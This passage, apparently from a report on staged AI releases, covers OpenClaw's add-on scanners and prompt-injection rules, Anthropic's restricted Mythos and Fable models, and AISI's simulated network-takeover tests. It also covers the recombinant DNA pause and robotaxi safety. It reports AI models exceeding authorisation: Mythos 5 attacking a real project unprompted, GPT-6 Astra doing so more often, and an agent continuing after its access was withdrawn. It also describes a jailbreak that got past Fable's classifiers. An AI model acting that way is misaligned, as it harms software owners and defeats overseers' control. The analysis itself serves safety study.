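About 78 per cent of the add-ons had neither a star nor a comment, so there was little public sign that anyone had reviewed them. Of the add-ons with readable instructions, 85 per cent mentioned at least one sensitive action, such as running commands or using the network. Many useful add-ons need to do these things, so mentioning them is not evidence of bad intent, but it is a reason for someone to check the add-ons.

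ClawHub relied mainly on three automatic scanners. They gave conflicting results for 23,702 (38 per cent) of the 61,990 add-ons that all three had checked, partly because they look for different things. Koc and colleagues found that one scanner, which examines an add-on's instructions and the powers it requests, flagged only 14 of the 206 add-ons that the registry classed as malicious. Conventional antivirus programs caught most of the others.

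To test the scanners, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 add-ons without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner had flagged about 61 per cent of the add-ons that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst about 22 per cent. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the add-ons that no scanner had flagged. These estimates cover only a pool of 276 add-ons whose files exactly matched an older archive, so the rates for the whole registry could be quite different. The reviewers' concerns also went beyond malice to include other problems, such as privacy risks.

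Stricter scanners would wrongly flag more harmless add-ons. Steinberger reports that in one month the registry's team handled about 460 appeals from authors whose add-ons the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

### Did openness make OpenClaw safer?

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because anyone could inspect its code, and he has some good evidence. O'Reilly, who had revealed the open control pages, took charge of security and trust at the project, according to a copy of OpenClaw's security policy. NVIDIA and Tencent contributed engineers, and OpenAI provided a tool for finding flaws. Steinberger used to publish new versions by himself, but by spring each one went through scripted checks and needed approval.

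He also reports that between 10 January and 30 April 2026, people filed 1,309 security advisories, which are reports of possible flaws. The project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 marked critical, it published 14 and rejected 95.

These figures show that many people were looking for flaws and that the maintainers did a lot of work. Steinberger's complaint about worthless reports is believable, because the maintainers of PHP and of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had the same problem in 2026. But 535 accepted reports in 110 days is nearly five a day, and many of them described weaknesses in software that people were already using. We also can't tell from the total how many flaws remain, because a project could reach 535 after finding nearly all its flaws or only a tenth of them.

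The project sets its own rules for which security reports are valid. Under its trust model, a report of prompt injection counts only if the attack also gets past another barrier, such as a login or a sandbox. This rule is reasonable for programmers, who cannot fix a language model with a patch, but an owner can still lose files to an injected instruction that the project does not count.

Steinberger adds that fewer reports came in as the software improved. Fading interest could also explain some of the decline, since Xiong and Zhang found that new issues on the project's GitHub page peaked in March. The registry became harder for outsiders to check because its public archive of add-on files went offline between March and June and it stopped showing users' comments.

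An outside audit is better evidence than the number of advisories. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in a review that OpenAI supported. Two were high severity and none were critical, and the project has fixed all that needed action. Many involved permissions, such as an agent continuing a long task after its owner had withdrawn its access.

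Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. It keeps passwords out of the text sent to the language model and shows users where an add-on comes from before they install it. But TechSpot notes that sandboxing is still off by default, much as the Windows XP firewall was until Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing effort changed that.

The length of the safety lag depends on the type of harm. The project fixed the malicious-link flaw within days and most of the weaknesses in its own code within months, but it has no comparable fix for prompt injection. Nobody has measured whether the average owner is now less likely to lose data or money, so the claim that OpenClaw became safer is based on the number of repairs rather than on a fall in harm.

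### Dots and Muse

According to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026), OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, and OpenClaw moved to a foundation that OpenAI supports. In his announcement, Steinberger said his next goal was an agent that "even my mum can use", and that this would take much more thought about safety (quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI*, 2026).

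OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. It offered them first to customers on its more expensive plans and extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Muse, Meta's competing agent, spread much faster than OpenClaw had. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half.

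These products avoid some of OpenClaw's problems. A company that runs an agent as a service can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, and they have no control page to leave open by mistake. OpenAI also released Dots in stages, although it chose the first users by what they paid rather than by how well they understood the risks.

The danger Willison described remains. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects, so they combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. OpenAI could have held back sending and buying at first, but an assistant that only reads is much less useful. The customers also differ from OpenClaw's first users, many of whom were hobbyists the project had openly warned. Someone who buys a finished product from a large company has more reason to assume it is safe.

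## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, 2026: release restricted over hacking ability

On 7 April 2026, a few months after OpenClaw reached the public with its dangers unsolved, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. It was a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Anthropic reported at launch that the model had already found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

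Anthropic released the model only to organisations that build or defend important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to its *Project Glasswing* web page. OpenAI had staged GPT-2's release mainly by model size, whereas Anthropic provided the full model and limited who could use it.

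### From April to July

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations; President Trump signs an order on reviewing AI models |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreigners from both models, and Anthropic takes them offline |
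| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for about 100 US organisations; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 Sol generally available |

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were good enough at hacking to need one. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Officials had 60 days to set up the review and had not finished when they began restricting particular models later that month.

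On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was the public version. Its main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detected one about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the safeguards against hacking, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

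Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions triggered the safeguards. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a short trial.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. A week before the launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, still said that neither Anthropic nor any other developer it knew of had developed safeguards strong enough for general release. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so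 it may have finished the safeguards in that last week, but outsiders had very little time to check them.

Fable 5 was available for three days. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar foreign nationals, both inside the United States and abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the ban as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

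According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

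Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but an outside expert came to a similar view. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to about 100 approved American organisations, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). Releasing it before Fable 5 makes sense if officials trusted known users more than they trusted the classifiers. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Its new classifier blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of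 the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June the US government asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not yet launched. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes this as the first such advance request to an American AI company. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

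OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted a limited preview as a short-term step but said it should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. OpenAI had rated Sol below "Critical", the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety policy. In tests on the Chrome and Firefox browsers' code, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

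Box, a software company that offers GPT-5.6 to its customers, gives 9 July as the release date. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* that by the next day anyone could use the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming tool Codex or its API. The preview had lasted 13 days.

A preview that short, with about 20 customers, could show whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, one of the things OpenAI wanted to learn. But it could show very little about how criminals would use the model, because criminals were unlikely to be among those customers.

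### What a head start requires

Restricting a model gives defenders time, but they still have to find the flaws, report them to the software's maintainers, get them fixed, and get the fixes installed before attackers have equally good tools. Losses multiply across these four steps. If half of the remaining flaws make it through each step, only one in sixteen is fixed on users' machines.

Glasswing was very good at the first step, finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according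 to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those.

The "confirmed" category is fairly broad, since it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude also tended to rate flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared flaws that both had rated, and found that Claude called 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3 per cent high or critical.

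The second step, reporting, was much slower. By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, about 13 per cent of those its models had flagged. It sent 3,225 of these reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports after such a check. A person has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write it up, and Anthropic says this work limits how quickly it can report flaws. Some reports also came too late. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had already fixed before Anthropic reported them.

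### How many flaws did anyone fix?

Glasswing's weakest published results concern repairs. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the dashboard's figures for 22 May, which can be used as a baseline for changes over the next five months.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
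| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, even though the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three.

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches: most of the reports were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. By November, the 90 days had passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of them would still have had no known patch. Some probably didn't need one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of those reports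 without checking them, and many described minor problems. Of the 530 that it estimated to be of high or critical severity, 75 had a patch by May.

The published records are also inconsistent. When Garrity examined them about five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic updated the list rarely and in bulk, which may explain part of the gap. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writing that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

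Companies can fix their own code much faster than open-source projects can, because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, Anthropic explains. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security service used Opus 4.7, a model already on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Glasswing's partners may therefore have been fixing their 10,000 flaws faster than open-source projects were fixing theirs, but the May update gave no total for the partners' fixes.

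Anthropic's figures don't cover the fourth step, when users install the fix. They count a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and the dashboard carries a warning that users may not have installed it. The Windows worms spread because many users had not installed fixes that were already available.

### Epoch AI's review

Whether the restrictions were worthwhile depends partly on how much Mythos added to what attackers could already do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated finding flaws from writing exploits for them, two abilities that Anthropic had announced together.

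On exploits, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of the trend since early 2025. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Serious flaws recorded at 21 major organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

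The strongest evidence for doubting Mythos's abilities came from curl, a data-transfer tool whose code other AI scanners had already examined. Mythos reported five flaws in it, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so this result may not apply to neglected software.

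Attackers need a working exploit, whereas defenders can often repair a flaw without one. If Mythos improved on earlier models mainly in writing exploits, withholding it denied attackers the ability that had improved most. In that case, defenders could also have started much of their search for flaws earlier, with models already on sale. Mythos still helped defenders by producing fewer mistaken reports, partly because it could prove a flaw was real by exploiting it, and this saves time at the slowest part of the process.

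### The Institute's test networks

To test models in conditions closer to a real attack, AISI placed them inside simulated company networks and told them to take over. Taking over the first network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

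| Results published in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |
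| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April results. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Glasswing partners had received a newer version, which AISI tested in May, so the April results understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was restricting.

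These networks were easier to attack than most real targets because the models started with access, faced no defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) partly answered that question for OpenAI's newer models. Both models found routes the designers had not built in. The test still had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. Even so, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency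 responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### A "Critical" model on general release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, and found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top category.

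OpenAI released it anyway, with safeguards against hacking that limit what the public version will do, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5. In June the government had asked for a short list of customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A few months after that request, a far more capable model was in public use. This progression is reasonable if safeguards improved faster than hacking ability, but the tests described here do not establish that. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off, so the test measures what an attacker would gain by defeating them, not how hard it would be to do so.

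Limiting access to approved customers and filtering requests do not address the risk that a model will attack without being asked. In July, Mythos 5 carried out an unauthorised attack on a real software project during a test by AISI, the kind of careful, expert user that restricted access is supposed to favour. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

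### Could attackers use cheaper models?

Withholding an expensive model mostly inconveniences defenders if a cheap one can do the same work. Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can withdraw them. In July, AISI found that two of the best, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long run on a test network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek may need more runs to succeed, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

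Open models still appeared to trail Mythos. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, while Mythos 5 almost completed the network. AISI and its American counterpart also found that Kimi K3, another open model, trailed the leading American models. The objection is much stronger if it is that open models would soon catch up. If the seven-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, an equally capable open model would have appeared in early November. At that point, 12 per cent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a known patch. AISI warned that its estimate might not predict how soon open models would match a jump as large as Mythos's. Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June.

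### Who received access?

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* described Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Anthropic defends this by arguing that such companies protect everyone who uses their software. One fix by Microsoft or Apple can reach hundreds of millions of people. The June expansion also brought in power, water and healthcare organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect over 100 million people.

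That is a good reason to start with large suppliers, but doing so does not help a small hospital that writes some of its own software or a volunteer who maintains a program alone. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The money also went mainly to model use, with $25 in credits for every $1 donated to open-source security groups. Volunteers can use credits to find flaws and write patches, but are not paid for the time they spend reviewing those patches.

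The June directive narrowed access further. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only American organisations could use it, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Excluding foreign organisations can leave Americans at risk too, because the person best placed to fix a flaw in widely used software may live abroad.

### Did officials have the authority to choose?

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the Trump administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", with no law, process or oversight. Stamos told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action against Fable had any factual basis, and that the action would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

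The administration's best defence is that it had to act quickly. Congress had passed no law for this situation, the models were new, and a temporary restriction is easier to reverse than the leak of an attack tool. David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington in April but accepted that there was "some truth" in its warning about Mythos. OpenAI also agreed to its limited preview without a formal order. But it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing, because the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to take its models offline two weeks earlier.

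Government evidence that outsiders had not seen would weaken Stamos's objection but not Trahan's, because officials can reach a correct decision in an arbitrary way. If a company cannot predict what will trigger a ban, neither it nor its customers can prepare for one.

Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique described there would score very low on the first measure. A published scale would make decisions more predictable, but Anthropic was drafting it with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All four companies sell AI models whose release could depend on the scores.

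### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April. If few serious attacks followed the restricted release, the head start may have worked, the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic feared, or criminals may have been slow to change their methods.

The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more widely. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported similar results for the two models, but those results came from the weaker early version of Mythos. On Epoch AI's index, the version that Glasswing partners received was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. However, the partners were already repairing software by then, so GPT-5.5's record does not show what an unrestricted release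 would have done to unprepared defenders.

The benefit of the repairs is just as hard to isolate. Some of the flaws that Mythos found would have stayed hidden for years, but somebody else fixed 18 of them first, which suggests that others would have been found within weeks anyway. Anthropic could have learned more by scanning open-source projects in random order and comparing attacks on the projects it scanned early with attacks on those it had not yet scanned.

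Anthropic's public ledger may provide some evidence later. For each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, the ledger contains a hash, a short code computed from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check whether they match the hash. If attackers exploit one of these flaws, outsiders will be able to see that Anthropic already knew about it and roughly how long it had gone unfixed.

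## Cases where caution came first, and how often alarms were false

The restrictions on Mythos are too recent to judge. A better test is the 1974 decision by biologists to hold back recombinant DNA, a powerful new technique, before it was known to have hurt anyone.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 researchers in California could join a foreign gene to a small ring of DNA and put it into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the gene every time it divided. The technique could provide cheap supplies of human proteins such as insulin. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed an experiment to give it DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

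In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would copy DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (Greenfieldboyce, 2025) reports that researchers stopped voluntarily, and that about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 24 February 1975. According to Michigan Public (2025), some of them worried that new genes might turn laboratory bacteria into pathogens.

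Scientists at the meeting agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should still wait. The full pause had lasted about seven months.

### Matching containment to risk

The scientists at Asilomar wanted stricter safeguards for experiments with greater estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this principle. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practices, to P4, the kind of sealed facility used for the deadliest germs.

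They also set three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which already survives poorly in the human gut. EK2 meant a strain that scientists had weakened so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 meant a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals.

| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required in 1976 |
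|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| The most dangerous pathogens | prohibited |

Physical and biological barriers multiply each other's effect. If a million EK2 bacteria escaped down a drain, the expected number able to preserve the foreign DNA would be about 0.01. A weaker strain could therefore make up for a less secure room, as in the two options for primate DNA.

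The danger levels were educated guesses. Human and other primate DNA ranked highest because any virus hidden in it seemed the most likely to infect people. Biologists then tested some of the guesses. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain could not become an epidemic germ by accident. Researchers also ran one of the feared experiments inside a P4 laboratory, putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules from January 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

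### Why scientists kept to the pause

Only a few laboratories could do the work in 1974. The inventors of the technique had signed the letter, and most American laboratories in the field depended on NIH grants. The pause covered only certain experiments, and a meeting to reconsider it was months away. Little money was at stake yet. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, opened in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar.

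Compliance became harder as competition grew. In early 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a ring of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified ring.

A meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, had no comparable focus. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes attendees whose interests, spread over five themes, were too varied for a single debate like the original. People can agree on a pause more easily when they all know which experiments it covers.

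### Prevented harm or delayed work?

No known outbreak has come from a recombinant DNA experiment of the kind that worried Berg. Containment may have prevented one, or the experiments may have posed little danger in the first place. After 1979, the rules became much looser and the number of experiments grew enormously, but still no outbreak followed, so the danger from ordinary experiments was probably very small from the start. This reasoning doesn't extend to experiments with the genes of deadly pathogens, which laboratories still handle under strict rules.

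James Watson, one of the eleven who signed the letter, later regretted it. The rules delayed some valuable work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to a military laboratory in England to find a P4 facility, and the experiment failed because of contamination. Genentech avoided the restriction by building the gene chemically, and announced that September that it had made human insulin. Diabetics could already use insulin from pigs and cattle, so a delay of a few months did them little harm.

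The pause was a reasonable decision given the evidence available in 1974. Nobody could rule out a new infectious disease, delaying a few experiments by seven months was a small sacrifice, and scientists used the following years to find out whether the danger was real.

Some anniversary reassessments focus more on who made the decisions than on the bacteria. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended the 1975 meeting, told Michigan Public that fear of the dangers had prompted it, but that most of the scientists there were more excited than worried about the research ahead. GMWatch (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's observation that the organisers left human genetic modification and deliberate misuse off the agenda. *Taking responsibility*, an anniversary essay, argues that such self-regulation may protect scientists' independence in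 the short run but has ultimately led to distrust.

The narrow agenda had drawbacks, but it let experts agree in four days on how to contain a bacterium, whereas they could not have settled whether people should alter human genes. The public also had reason to want a say, since an escaped germ could have infected people outside the labs. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at the city's universities while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra precautions.

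### Waymo and Cruise

The safety of robotaxis is easier to judge than that of bacteria because people already count road crashes. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by American insurers. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also expanded city by city, but faster. It began carrying the public in San Francisco in 2022 and was operating in Phoenix, Austin and Houston by the autumn of 2023.

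On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her. The robotaxi then misjudged what had happened and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video showing the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but had not pointed out the dragging. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

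Staging made this failure easier to contain. California could withdraw the permits within 22 days, and Cruise could stop every car it ran. But staging depends on the maker telling the truth about what goes wrong, because otherwise the regulator has no sound basis for allowing the next stage.

Crash reports can't show whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than Waymo's, because only Waymo had published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. IIHS examined reports from 2021 to 2024 and found 50 Cruise crashes and 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. Cruise announced in 2023 that its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles, but an average like that is little help in predicting how a car will behave with a person trapped underneath it.

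### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Robotaxi companies have to report even small bumps, but people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To compare them fairly, IIHS removed duplicates and minor incidents, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates. Waymo's own figures, released on 24 September, cover 271.3 million miles (Waymo, 2026).

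| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reportable to police, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

When comparing injury crashes, Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of those by human drivers go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

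The results vary more by city. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two measures cover different years and levels of severity. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for the busier parts of each city where its cars spend most of their time, which probably widens the gap in San Francisco.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. With so few expected, chance could easily hide a real difference. Waymo accepts this and does not report deaths separately.

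The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi can beat it without being better than a sober, attentive person. The figures don't adjust for the time of day, and Waymo's cities have little snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

### Waymo on freeways and near school buses

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where its robotaxis later had problems. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A robotaxi recall usually means a software update.

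In November California barred Waymo from its freeways because three of the company's robotaxis had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get around a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Officials called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Days later Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, while another report gave 3,871. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

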